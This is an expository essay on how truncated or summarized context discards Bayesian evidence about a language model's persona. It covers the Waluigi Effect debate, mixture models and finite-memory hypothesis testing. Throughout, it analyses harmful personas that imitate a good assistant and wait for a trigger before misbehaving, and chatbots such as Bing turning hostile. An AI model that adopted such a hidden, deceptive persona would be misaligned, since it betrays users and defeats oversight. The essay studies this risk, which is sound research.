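# How truncated, summarized and under-used context discards evidence about a language model's persona

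## Why good behaviour was expected to accumulate as evidence

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. To write a reply, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can condition on at once. A plain chatbot has no record of a conversation outside this window, and its parameters stay the same between turns, so an earlier turn can influence a later reply only as text in the window.

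Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining fits the model's parameters to predict a large body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then adjusts the parameters so that the model answers like a helpful assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate replies and training makes the highly rated kind more probable. A company that deploys the model usually begins each conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions describing the assistant and its rules.

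Predicting human text well requires working out what sort of character is writing it. A persona here is a character whose traits predict the text a model produces, such as a helpful assistant or a deceiver posing as one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah base their account of model behaviour, the persona selection model, on this idea. As *R$^2$A* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining gives a model the capacity to simulate many personas, and post-training and context together shape which one it expresses. A harmful persona would act against users or rules, though it may behave well until then.

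If context helps to select the persona, a long record of good conduct should favour a good one. A saboteur would probably have slipped at some point in five hundred turns, so each honest and useful turn should make a saboteur a little less likely. This holds only while the record reaches the model. When a conversation outgrows the context window, software cuts the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. Even text that stays in the window may influence the model less than it should. The question came up in March 2023, in a dispute on the forum LessWrong about whether chatbots must eventually turn bad.

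### Adding up evidence

Take two personas, a good one G and a harmful one H. The prior is the weight each has before the model has read any of the conversation. There are several priors to keep apart, because the pretrained model, the post-trained model and the post-trained model given its system prompt may weight the same two characters very differently. Once some text x is in the context, Bayes' rule gives the new weights, the persona posterior. It is simplest as a statement about odds:

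$$\frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(G \mid x)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(x \mid H)}{P(x \mid G)}$$

The last factor compares how probable the text is under each persona. Text shifts the odds only to the extent that these probabilities differ, no matter how long or pleasant it is. A correct recipe for lentil soup is almost no evidence about the persona, since a saboteur waiting for an opportunity would give the same recipe.

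Over many turns the ratios multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid x_1 \ldots x_n)}{P(G \mid x_1 \ldots x_n)} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(G)} + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x_t \mid H, x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})}{P(x_t \mid G, x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})}$$

The left side is the log-odds. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose the harmful persona would produce a certain kind of courteous reply 80 per cent as often as the good one. Each such reply adds only 0.22 nats in favour of the good persona, but thirty of them add 6.7 nats and multiply the odds by about 800, provided that they are independent given the persona and all stay in the sum.

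### The model as a mixture

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave this picture a formal version. They treat a model's distribution over text as a weighted sum of components, for instance one for each source of training data. For any given behaviour, such as politeness, they sort the components into two groups and add up each group:

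$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

Here $P_{-}$ is the ill-behaved component, $P_{+}$ is the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of $P_{-}$ before any prompt, including a system prompt. The analysis focuses on RLHF-trained models, so $\alpha$ is mostly the post-trained model's prior.

The sum applies to whole sequences of sentences. For the next sentence alone, the weights depend on what came before. After a context s, the weight of the ill-behaved component is

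$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_{+}(s)}{P_{-}(s)}}$$

Dividing this by the weight of the well-behaved component gives $\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$, which is again Bayes' rule in odds form. The reweighting therefore follows from conditioning a mixture on text and needs no separate mechanism for choosing a persona.

How fast the weights move depends on how much the components' text differs. Wolf and colleagues call one component β-distinguishable from another if text drawn from it keeps supplying, on average, more than β nats of evidence per sentence, however much text came before. To estimate a realistic β, they compared Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model from Meta, with a copy they had tuned towards disagreeable statements. They got about 20 nats per sentence, enough for one sentence to multiply the odds by nearly half a billion. The tuned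 copy is a stand-in, because nobody can extract a model's true components. The measured text also came from the ill-behaved copy, which misbehaves openly, and a polite sentence that a hidden saboteur could equally have written carries far less than 20 nats.

In the paper's analysis of conversations, good behaviour accumulates as evidence. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the context and makes later refusals more probable. Early replies most likely come from the well-behaved component, so they strengthen it. A user who wants to make the model behave badly must then supply more text than a single prompt would have needed, and the extra amount grows with the length of the model's replies. The calculation assumes that all earlier text stays in the context. The paper lets contexts have any length to simplify the notation, but according to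 a footnote, they could be restricted to the length of the context window.

### The argument that collapse is inevitable

The dispute began with a post by Cleo Nardo (2023), *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. The post mainly claims that training a model to have some property makes the exact opposite easier to elicit. The effect is named after Waluigi, the crooked counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. Nardo calls the well-behaved character that a developer wants a luigi, and its opposite, which often pretends to be the luigi, a waluigi.

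The running example is a chatbot, Bob, whose prompt establishes that he hates croissants. When asked, Bob says they are terrible. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and lives under a tyranny that forbids them. Nardo expects a model trained on novels to give weight to the same possibility, for three overlapping reasons. First, rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Second, specifying a character takes a lot of information, but reversing its values afterwards takes very little more. Third, stories with a protagonist usually also have an antagonist with the opposite traits. These reasons concern the prior, and they explain why the harmful opposite might have enough weight to worry about.

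The argument for collapse starts with Bob as a mixture of two characters, one who sincerely hates croissants and one who only pretends to. The pretender is likely to say some lines that the sincere character is very unlikely to say, such as a declaration of love for croissants, and one such line permanently removes the sincere character from the mixture. No line does the same to the pretender, because he might say anything the sincere character would. Since there is some chance of a revealing line at every token, Nardo concluded that the harmful characters are attractor states and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

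Nardo's post cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as evidence. In early 2023 Bing had turned rude or rebellious in several published conversations, and according to Nardo it had never been seen turning polite again. Readers disputed this. One reported that Bing sometimes went back to being a fairly normal assistant, and that ChatGPT gave one forbidden answer under a jailbreak and then returned to its usual manner. Another described a prompt about a character called VAUNT, who often took over the world by force and then, in roughly half of the runs, became benevolent at around the thirtieth event. Neither side's evidence was systematic, but a few returns to good behaviour are enough to refute the claim that they never happen.

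### Gao's objection and Hebbar's example

Leo Gao, commenting on the post, disputed the inference that collapse is certain if it can happen at every step and can't be reversed. Collapse would be certain if its chance stayed the same. At 1 per cent per step, for example, fewer than one conversation in 20,000 would get through 1,000 steps. But on the Bayesian picture the chance changes, because each step without a collapse raises the probability that none will ever come, provided the good persona has any prior weight.

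Vivek Hebbar supplied a toy example. The good persona always outputs A. The harmful one outputs A or B with equal probability. Each starts with a weight of one half. An A is twice as probable under the good persona, so every A doubles the odds in its favour, which is 0.69 nats. After n A's in a row the odds are $2^n$ to 1, and the harmful persona's weight is

$$\frac{1}{2^n + 1}$$

The next output is a B with half that probability, because the harmful persona produces a B only half the time.

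| A's so far | Weight of the harmful persona | Chance that the next output is B | Chance of getting this far without a B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 5/8 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 0.516 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 0.5005 |

The last column is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 2^{-n})$, which falls towards one half as $n$ grows. So the chance of ever seeing a B is one half, the same as the harmful persona's prior weight, but Nardo's argument requires a chance of one.

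Another commenter reached the same limit with strings of zeros and ones, and explained why it holds. Suppose one generates text step by step, each time drawing the next output from a mixture of the personas at their current weights and then updating the weights. The resulting distribution over whole texts is exactly the same as if one had drawn a single persona at the start and let it write everything. The repeated draws therefore add no risk beyond that one initial draw. If the harmful persona starts with a weight of 1 per cent, the chance that it ever shows itself is at most 1 per cent, however long the conversation.

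A reply to that comment conceded that the post's original argument was sloppy, and said that with perfect Bayesian updating and an infinite context, the weights form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. The toy example shows how this is consistent with the asymmetry Nardo noticed. The harmful persona's weight starts at 1/2. With probability 3/4 the first output is an A and the weight falls to 1/3, and with probability 1/4 it is a B and the weight jumps to 1. The average is still 1/2 because the rare large jumps balance the frequent small falls. In the comments, Nardo granted that "attractor" might be the wrong word but still relied on this asymmetry, in which the good characters gain weight slowly and reversibly, while the harmful one can go to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there.

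Even the permanence arises only because the example's good persona gives B a probability of exactly zero. Language models compute their output probabilities with a function called softmax, which never returns zero, and a comment on Nardo's later post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* pointed out that they can therefore never enter a state from which return is strictly impossible. Suppose the good persona produced a B once in a million outputs. A single B would then be strong evidence against it, about 13 nats, but nineteen further A's would cancel that.

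### What the convergence depends on

Gao's objection is mathematically correct under five conditions, which the toy example is built to satisfy: the good persona has positive prior weight, the two personas behave differently enough to tell apart, each keeps the same character throughout, the model updates by Bayes' rule, and it remembers everything said perfectly. The dispute about long conversations is mainly about memory, but the other conditions can't be taken for granted either.

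A commenter, TekhneMakre, doubted whether the good persona in Gao's argument has any prior weight, because that persona is good forever and it is unclear why a language model's hypotheses should include one like that. One can describe a character as a complete course of behaviour for all time, or as a rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. It may be possible to translate between the two, but they suggest different priors, and a prior that rules nothing out in one form may rule something out in the other. Suppose every rule leaves at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad act at each turn, however good the history. Each next good act can still be nearly certain, but the probability of an unbroken good record is at most 37 per cent over 1,000 turns and less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 turns, and the weight on "good forever" is zero.

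TekhneMakre raised this as an informal question and did not show that real models are like that. If they are, a bad line will come eventually, even with perfect memory. But this does not establish Nardo's conclusion, because a mostly good character with occasional lapses would also produce such a line, and the model need not continue as a villain afterwards.

In practice, it matters more how distinguishable the personas' behaviour is. The harmful persona in Hebbar's example misbehaves half the time, which makes it very easy to rule out. One that misbehaves once in a thousand turns yields about 0.001 nats per good turn, so halving its odds takes about 693 good turns. In the thread, Nardo argued that training would already have eliminated the fifty-fifty kind. On this view, the remaining harmful personas are deceptive from the start, each waiting for its own trigger phrase. Until that phrase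 appears, such a persona writes what the good one writes, so good behaviour is no evidence against it, and its weight after a thousand good turns is still its prior weight. Another commenter suggested an intermediate case, in which new evidence of sincerity becomes harder to find and the good persona's weight rises from 0.5 to, say, 0.8 and stops there. Even an endless conversation would then contribute only about 1.4 nats.

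Personas stay fixed in this scheme partly by definition. An assistant that is sincere for 500 turns and then goes bad counts as a harmful persona from the first turn. But there are many ways to divide a distribution into components, and a planned chapter mentioned in the same thread warned that this could leave the theory of simulated characters "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Wolf and colleagues can always write a model as a mixture, since any distribution is one. Doing so is informative only if the components are stable and their behaviour differs measurably.

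Some measurements loosely fit Bayesian updating. When a model reads text in the voice of a character that its prompt did not mention, the text is at first much more surprising than it would be under a matching prompt, but the gap shrinks over several dozen tokens. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) speculatively interprets this as a shift of weight away from the assistant. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), an internal measure of which persona is speaking moved towards the right one as first-person statements accumulated, reaching 0.96 on average for three personas. This movement does not show that the updates follow Bayes' rule, which the paper could not check because nobody knows a pretrained model's true prior over personas.

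Deployed models plainly fail the condition of perfect memory. Several participants replied to Gao that once old turns leave the context window, the evidence in them no longer counts toward the total. In *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo describes a model with a fixed window as a finite-state Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, which here is the text in the window. If the window holds ten outputs, all A's, the probabilities for the next output are the same whether the model has produced ten A's or ten million.

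## How much evidence a bounded window can hold

Tom Shlomi used this property of windows to answer Gao. Shlomi kept Hebbar's two personas, the good one that always outputs A and the harmful one that outputs A or B with equal probability, but let the model see only the last ten outputs. Shlomi also made the harmful persona output B forever after its first B, because that B has already revealed it as harmful.

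Ten A's in a row reduce the harmful persona's weight to 1/1,025, and it can't fall further because the window holds only ten outputs. The chance that the next output is a B therefore stays at 1/2,050, so a B is certain to appear eventually. When it does, the good persona's weight drops to zero and every further output is a B. Gao's objection fails here because the chance of this collapse stops shrinking.

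In log-odds, the sum over the whole conversation becomes a sum over the last $w$ turns:

$$\log \frac{P(H \mid \text{window})}{P(G \mid \text{window})} = \log \frac{P(H)}{P(G)} + \sum_{s=t-w+1}^{t} e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the evidence, in nats, that turn $s$ supplies given the earlier turns still visible. Negative values favour the good persona. Each A contributes −0.69 nats, so a window of ten turns can hold 6.9 nats in the good persona's favour and a window of a hundred can hold 69, however long the conversation is.

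Abram Demski argued that in any language model with limited memory, old evidence eventually drops out, so the harmful persona's probability becomes very small but never reaches zero. Demski concluded that a long enough run should contain the transition after all.

Nardo agreed that a finite window favours characters that a short text can establish, and took these to be mostly the harmful ones. That is true in the toy example, where a single B establishes the harmful persona and no number of A's can rule it out. But this follows from how the example defines the personas, and a harmful persona that no single line could reveal would not have this advantage. Nardo also withdrew the word "inevitable". A model can fall into other states that are nearly impossible to leave, such as repeating one word endlessly, and a run might end there before any harmful character appears.

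### How long the wait is

The thread's argument holds whether "eventually" means an hour or longer than the universe will last, but its practical importance depends on which. The waiting times below are calculated from the toy example and do not come from the commenters. With $w$ A's in the window, the chance of a B at each step is $\frac{1}{2(2^w+1)}$, so the mean wait is $2^{w+1}+2$ outputs.

| Outputs in the window | Lowest weight of the harmful persona | Mean wait for a B once the window is full of A's |
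|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 66 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 2,050 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,577 | 2,097,154 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Each extra output in the window roughly doubles the mean wait. At one output per second, a window of 100 would give a mean wait of about 8 × 10²² years. But with a window of ten, the loss is serious. A model with perfect memory that has just produced ten A's has only a 1/1,025 chance of ever producing a B. After the same ten A's, a model with a ten-output window is more likely than not to produce a B within the next 1,421 outputs.

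Chris van Merwijk also noted, from memory, that collapses seemed to emerge sooner than the size of GPT-3's context window would suggest if lost evidence were the only cause. Demski suspected cherry-picking. If people mostly publish the conversations that go wrong, the published ones can't show how often or how early collapse happens. But van Merwijk's point doesn't depend on the rate. Until the window overflows, the windowed model behaves exactly like one with perfect memory. In the toy example, 49.95 per cent of all runs produce a B within the first ten outputs because the harmful persona starts with a weight of one half. A collapse in a conversation that still fits in the window is therefore evidence about the prior, or about how the model weighs the text it can see, and can't be evidence that forgetting caused it.

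### Getting stuck and recovering

The conclusion depends on Shlomi's assumption that the harmful persona outputs only B's after its first B. Suppose instead that it keeps mixing A's and B's equally, as Hebbar described. The first B still reduces the good persona's weight to zero, but that B drops out of the window after ten more outputs. If those ten outputs are all A's, the window contains exactly what it did before the collapse, and the harmful persona's weight returns to 1/1,025.

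A fair coin takes 2,046 tosses on average to produce ten A's in a row. A run of $w$ requires a run of $w-1$ and then one more A, but half the time the next toss fails and the count goes back to zero. The mean number of tosses $E_w$ therefore satisfies $E_w = 2E_{w-1} + 2$ with $E_1 = 2$, which gives $E_w = 2^{w+1}-2$.

So the model alternates. It spends 2,050 steps on average with ten A's in view, then 2,046 steps with at least one B in view, and then starts again. The all-A state takes up 2,050 of every 4,096 steps. In that state the harmful persona's weight is 1/1,025, and in every other state it is 1. The average is

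$$\frac{2050}{4096} \times \frac{1}{1025} + \frac{2046}{4096} \times 1 = \frac{2 + 2046}{4096} = \frac{1}{2}$$

which is exactly the weight it started with.

The window drops evidence for the harmful persona after the same number of steps as evidence against it. Collapse is permanent in Shlomi's version only because the harmful persona outputs a B at every step. If it had even a 1% chance of outputting an A each time, ten A's in a row would eventually occur and the model would return to good behavior. The mean wait would be about 10²⁰ outputs, however, and the model would then behave well for only about 2,050 outputs before collapsing again.

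Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that real models have such leaks. Like Nardo, they treat a model as a Markov chain whose state is the text in the window, here up to $K$ tokens from a vocabulary of $T$. The chain passes through shorter texts once while the window fills. After that, each step adds a token and deletes the oldest. Since every token always has some chance of coming next, every full window can lead to every other one. The chain therefore has a single stationary distribution (the long-run share of time spent in each state), which does not depend on the prompt. Taken strictly, this means that a model that keeps extending its own text can't stay permanently in any persona, harmful or good.

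How soon this matters is another question. Zekri and colleagues bound the distance from the stationary distribution after $n$ steps by

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. For a tiny model with two tokens and a window of three, convergence took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1. Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random when one raises it. At a temperature of 2, convergence took about 30 steps. At 0.2, the chain had not converged after a million.

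The bound is useless for a full-sized model. The number of full windows is $T^K$, and the probabilities of reaching them from a given window sum to one, so the smallest can't exceed $1/T^K$. Zekri and colleagues put $T^{K+1}$ for GPT-3 at about 10⁹⁶³², which makes $\varepsilon$ smaller than 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰. Convergence may be much faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorem doesn't show that a conversation of realistic length comes near the long-run proportions. Nardo's "approximately absorbing" is a better description than "stuck" or "certain to recover". The chain also describes a model continuing its own text, whereas in a conversation the user keeps adding text.

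### The average over a long run

The average of exactly one half in the recovering case follows, under two conditions, from a general property of models that predict from a window.

The first condition is that every persona is stationary, meaning that a stretch of its text has the same probability wherever in the conversation it occurs. Hebbar's harmful persona is stationary, because it tosses the same coin at every step. Let the mixture of personas be $P$, with $\pi_k$ the prior weight of persona $k$. Suppose the $w$ outputs in the window are distributed as they would be in text from the mixture, with probability $P(x_1 \ldots x_w)$. The model draws its next output from $P(x_{w+1} \mid x_1 \ldots x_w)$, and the product of the two is $P(x_1 \ldots x_{w+1})$. Dropping the oldest output means summing over its possible values:

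$$\sum_{x_1} P(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_{w+1}) = P(x_2 \ldots x_{w+1})$$

Because the personas are stationary, the step does not change the distribution over windows. The probabilities the mixture gives to blocks of $w$ outputs are therefore a stationary distribution of the windowed model.

The second condition is that every window that can occur can eventually lead to every other. The chain then has only this one stationary distribution, and over a long run it visits each window in proportion to that window's probability. The average weight of persona $k$ is

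$$\sum_{x} P(x)\, P(k \mid x) = \sum_{x} \pi_k P_k(x) = \pi_k$$

where the sum runs over all possible windows. The long-run average of the posterior equals the prior.

A longer window makes the harmful persona's appearances rarer and longer but leaves its long-run share unchanged. In Hebbar's example, a quarter of all outputs are B's whether the window is one, ten or a hundred. With a window of one, the B's are scattered through the text. With a window of ten, they come in episodes averaging about 2,000 outputs, separated by clean stretches of similar length. With perfect memory, the model never switches between the two, so the same shares apply across conversations instead, with half staying clean forever and half containing B's for good. Forgetting therefore spreads the risk from some conversations to all of them, each for part of the time.

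The pattern is the same with a smaller prior weight. If the harmful persona starts with a weight of 1 per cent and the window holds ten outputs, clean stretches last 202,754 steps on average and the other stretches still last 2,046. The harmful persona's average weight is 1 per cent.

A window that has overflowed still holds evidence, so the model does not return to its prior. In the example with equal prior weights, the window holds ten outputs' worth of evidence, and the harmful persona's weight is either 1/1,025 or 1 at every moment after the window has filled, never near one half. Only the average over many changes of persona matches the starting weight, and that match can't be seen in a conversation too short to contain those changes.

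Both conditions can fail. If the good persona always outputs A and the harmful one always outputs B, no window of A's can lead to a window of B's. The first output shows which persona is present, and a window of one output preserves that evidence as well as perfect memory would, because every new output repeats it.

Shlomi's harmful persona breaks the first condition, since it behaves differently before and after its first B. The loss of evidence here also depends on the model treating the ten visible outputs as the first ten in the conversation. If an ideal reader knew that they were outputs 991 to 1,000, it could infer from ten visible A's that all thousand outputs had been A's, because any earlier B would have filled the window with B's. The odds would then be $2^{1000}$ to 1, and truncation would have lost no evidence.

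### Which harmful personas benefit from forgetting

A real harmful persona might misbehave far less often than Hebbar's. The table shows how much a clean record shifts the odds towards the good persona when the window holds 200 turns and when the model has access to 10,000.

| Evidence per good turn | 200 turns in the window | 10,000 turns remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | about 22,000 to 1 | about 10²¹⁷ to 1 |
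| 0.001 nats | 1.2 to 1 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0 nats | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The first row compares a persona that misbehaves on about one turn in twenty with one that never does. Truncation discards 490 nats here, but this hardly matters because 200 turns are enough to make the misbehaving persona improbable. If the two personas started with equal weight, the chance of misbehavior on the next turn would be about one in 440,000.

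In the second row, a persona that misbehaves once in a thousand turns starts with half the weight and still has 45 per cent after 200 clean turns. The chance of a bad act on the next turn is then about one in 2,200, and it stays there as long as the window is clean. If the window held 10,000 clean turns, the persona's weight would fall to one part in 22,000.

The last row covers personas that wait for a trigger, the kind Nardo thought would remain after training and worried about most. Forgetting good turns loses no evidence against these personas, so the finite-window argument is weakest for them.

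The slip rate that does most harm behind a window lies between these cases. Let a harmful persona with a small prior weight $\pi$ misbehave at random on a fraction $r$ of turns. After $w$ clean turns, the chance of a bad act on the next one is roughly

$$\pi\, r\, (1-r)^w$$

A clean window mostly rules out a persona that slips often, and a persona that almost never slips is unlikely to do so on the next turn, so the risk is greatest in between, at a slip rate of $r = \frac{1}{w+1}$, or about one slip per windowful of turns. With a window of 200 turns and a prior weight of 1 per cent, the chance that the model has this worst persona and misbehaves on the next turn is about one in 54,000. For a persona that slips once in twenty turns, the chance is about one in 57 million. If the model remembered 10,000 clean turns, they would provide 50 nats of evidence against the worst persona and practically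 eliminate it.

This makes the earlier waiting times less reassuring. Each addition to the window multiplies the wait for one particular persona, but doubling the window only halves the risk from whichever slip rate is worst for that window. The longer window rules out the previous worst case, and a persona that slips half as often replaces it. How much this matters depends on whether the prior gives such personas any weight. For a deployed chatbot, the relevant prior is that of the post-trained model given its system prompt, if the prompt stays in the window.

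Experiments can measure the evidence per token, at least for some personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports one such measure, the gap in surprise (the negative logarithm of a token's probability) between mismatched and matching prompts. But the roles in that experiment write in recognisable voices. A saboteur imitating an assistant would produce a far smaller gap, and the worst case above requires only 0.005 nats per turn.

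### What a better memory of the same size could do

Statisticians have known for more than fifty years that a window is a poor way to use a limited memory. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) studied how well any memory with $m$ states can decide between two hypotheses. An observer receives an endless series of independent observations, all from one of two known sources. After each observation, a fixed rule chooses the memory's next state using only its current state, the observation and chance. The observer guesses the source from the current state alone.

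Let $\gamma$ be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can supply, divided by the smallest. When the hypotheses are equally probable at the start, the lowest possible long-run error is

$$P^* = \frac{1}{1+\gamma^{(m-1)/2}}$$

If every observation has a bounded likelihood ratio, $\gamma$ is finite and some error always remains. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains the lower bound on this error using the likelihood ratio of each memory state, which is the time the memory spends in that state under one hypothesis divided by the time under the other. When the $m$ states are sorted by this ratio, neighbours differ by a factor of at most $\gamma$, so the two extreme states differ by a factor of at most $\gamma^{m-1}$. This limits how clearly the memory can separate the hypotheses.

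Hellman and Cover came arbitrarily close to the bound with what is now called a saturable counter, whose states form a row. The counter moves one step in one direction after the observation that most favours the first hypothesis, moves one step in the other direction after the observation that most favours the second, and ignores all other observations. When it is at either end, contrary evidence moves it away only with a small probability, so it spends nearly all its time at the ends, where a wrong guess is least likely.

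A window can do far worse than the best memory with the same number of states. Suppose a good persona gives a warm reply 60 per cent of the time and a harmful persona does so 40 per cent of the time. An observer who sees the last ten replies and judges by the majority is wrong 27 per cent of the time. Storing those ten replies in order takes 1,024 states. The formula gives an error rate of 23 per cent for a counter with only four states, and about 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for the best memory with 1,024.

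Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, made a similar contrast for a gambler who must find the better of two coins. An earlier scheme by Herbert Robbins let the gambler remember the last $k$ outcomes, which is a window. Cover and Hellman allowed any memory with $m$ states. If the coins come up heads 90 and 80 per cent of the time, a ten-state memory can choose the better one on close to 99.8 per cent of tosses. If the rates are 50 and 50.1 per cent, no 500-state memory, however well designed, can do better than about 73 per cent.

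A window also updates deterministically, so the same outputs always leave it in the same state. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that, for any memory size, there are problems on which every deterministic rule with that much memory does little better than guessing, while a randomized rule with two states is almost always right.

If one persona slips once in a thousand turns and another once in a million, an observer with a window of 200 turns usually sees a clean record from either. When the two personas are equally probable, the observer misidentifies the persona 41 per cent of the time. The observer could instead keep a single flag, which each slip sets and each good turn clears with a probability of about one in 31,600. The flag is then set 97 per cent of the time for the first persona and 3 per cent for the second, so one bit of memory and a source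 of randomness reduce the error to 3 per cent.

The flag responds slowly to a change of behaviour, staying set for tens of thousands of turns after the last slip, whereas a window reflects the change within 200 turns. The theorems assume that one source produces everything, so old observations never go out of date. They also cover only an outside observer judging a record. A model that writes the record itself draws each output from its current weights, and an error in those weights changes the text it will read next.

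A clock would help more than extra states. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, note that if the rule may change with time, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* describes an earlier four-state scheme that looks for ever longer unbroken runs of one outcome and changes its guess only when it finds one. The scheme needs to know how many observations have gone by, and storing that number takes memory that grows without limit unless something outside supplies it. In principle, a turn number supplied from outside would serve as the clock for a chatbot.

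All of these designs rely on the harmful persona leaving some trace. Managoli and Prabhakaran studied the case where an adversary controls the evidence. Each hypothesis has a set of permitted distributions, and at every step the adversary chooses one from the true hypothesis's set, knowing the past observations and the state of the observer's memory. The pair of distributions that is hardest to tell apart, one from each set, determines how fast the lowest achievable error shrinks as the number of memory states grows. An adversary who reacts to the observer's memory gains at most the equivalent of one state over one who always uses that pair. If the harmful persona's set includes the good persona's usual behaviour, the two distributions in the hardest pair are identical, so $\gamma$ equals 1 and the error is one half for a memory of any size.

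## What sliding windows remove and what survives them

In the toy example, an output that has left the window has no further effect on the model. Engineers use "sliding window" for several operations, and only truncation works this way. In truncation, an application deletes old turns and the model processes the rest from scratch. In sliding-window attention, the text stays, but some of the model's layers can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. In cache eviction, software deletes the model's stored calculations for old tokens but keeps the later ones, which drew on the old text.

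The differences come from how a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes text. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers, here called a state, for every token. A token's first state represents only the token itself. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the states of earlier tokens, so the later states of a word like "yes" can also represent the question it answered, and perhaps what sort of character is answering. The last token's final state determines the probabilities for the next token.

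Each attention layer computes a key and a value from each token's state. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they receive from it. Later text never changes the states of earlier tokens, so software can store their keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them for every new token.

### Deleting old turns

If an application deletes turns 1 to 800 and sends the model the rest, the model recomputes every state from the remaining text, so no state can depend on a deleted word. Truncation therefore matches the idealized finite window, and the earlier waiting times apply. A deleted turn can still affect the model if a later reply repeats part of it, but that reply is in the window and already counts as evidence.

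### Layers that look back a fixed distance

With sliding-window attention and a window of four tokens, token 10 draws on tokens 7 to 10 at the first layer. At the second layer it draws on the same four positions, but the state of token 7 now contains information from token 4. Two layers therefore reach back six tokens, although each reaches back only three. For $L$ layers and a window of $W$ tokens, DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the maximum reach as

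$$L(W-1)$$

*Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) rounds this reach to the number of layers times the window size. A model with 32 layers and a window of 200 turns could in principle draw on text nearly 6,400 turns back. But the formula shows only that information has a path from that text to the current turn. Each step mixes the old information with everything else in the window, and according to *Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), the old information survives only in part.

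Some models mix sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, repeats a pattern of three layers with a 2,048-token window and one layer with full attention, so every fourth layer can still read old turns directly. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) proposes a method in which lower layers keep access to the whole text and deeper layers lose access to more and more of the old tokens, because the lower layers have already passed those tokens' content forward.

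A conclusion about the persona takes up far less space than the evidence for it. The log-odds sum reduces 800 turns of evidence about two personas to one number, and a reader who kept that number could discard the text. The internal persona measure in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* suggests that real models may hold something like this number. Later tokens could receive it even after the text it came from has left the window, but the paper did not test whether they do.

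### Evicting stored states

Caching every token of a long conversation uses a lot of memory, so some software keeps only the latest $W$ positions. The model processes each new token using the states still in the cache. The software then adds the new token's keys and values and drops the oldest, without recomputing the rest. Information can travel as far as it does in sliding-window attention, but the model may never have trained with such a limit.

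Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache breaks many models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. On a long book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. The damage varied between models. For Falcon 7B, with a larger cache, dropping the older tokens only raised perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9.

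Xiao and colleagues explain that attention must distribute a total weight of one over the available tokens, even when none of them is useful. During training, models learn to put the surplus on the first few tokens, which the researchers call attention sinks. Evicting the sinks pushes that weight onto other tokens and disrupts the calculation. Their method, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens. According to *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, some newer designs use learnable sinks instead, which require additional post-training.

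Keeping the attention sinks, the first few tokens, preserves almost nothing about the persona. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the content of those tokens hardly mattered. The model also computes their states before it processes the rest of the conversation, so those states can't contain information about it. If a conversation turns into nonsense after eviction, the model may have lost its sinks, and that malfunction isn't evidence of a harmful persona.

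Xiao and colleagues did not claim that StreamingLLM extends a model's memory. Its perplexity nearly matched that of a model that reread the latest tokens from scratch, which suggests that information inherited from dropped tokens adds little to the prediction of ordinary text. But if a conclusion drawn from those tokens improved prediction by only a few nats in total, an average over tens of thousands of tokens would not reveal it.

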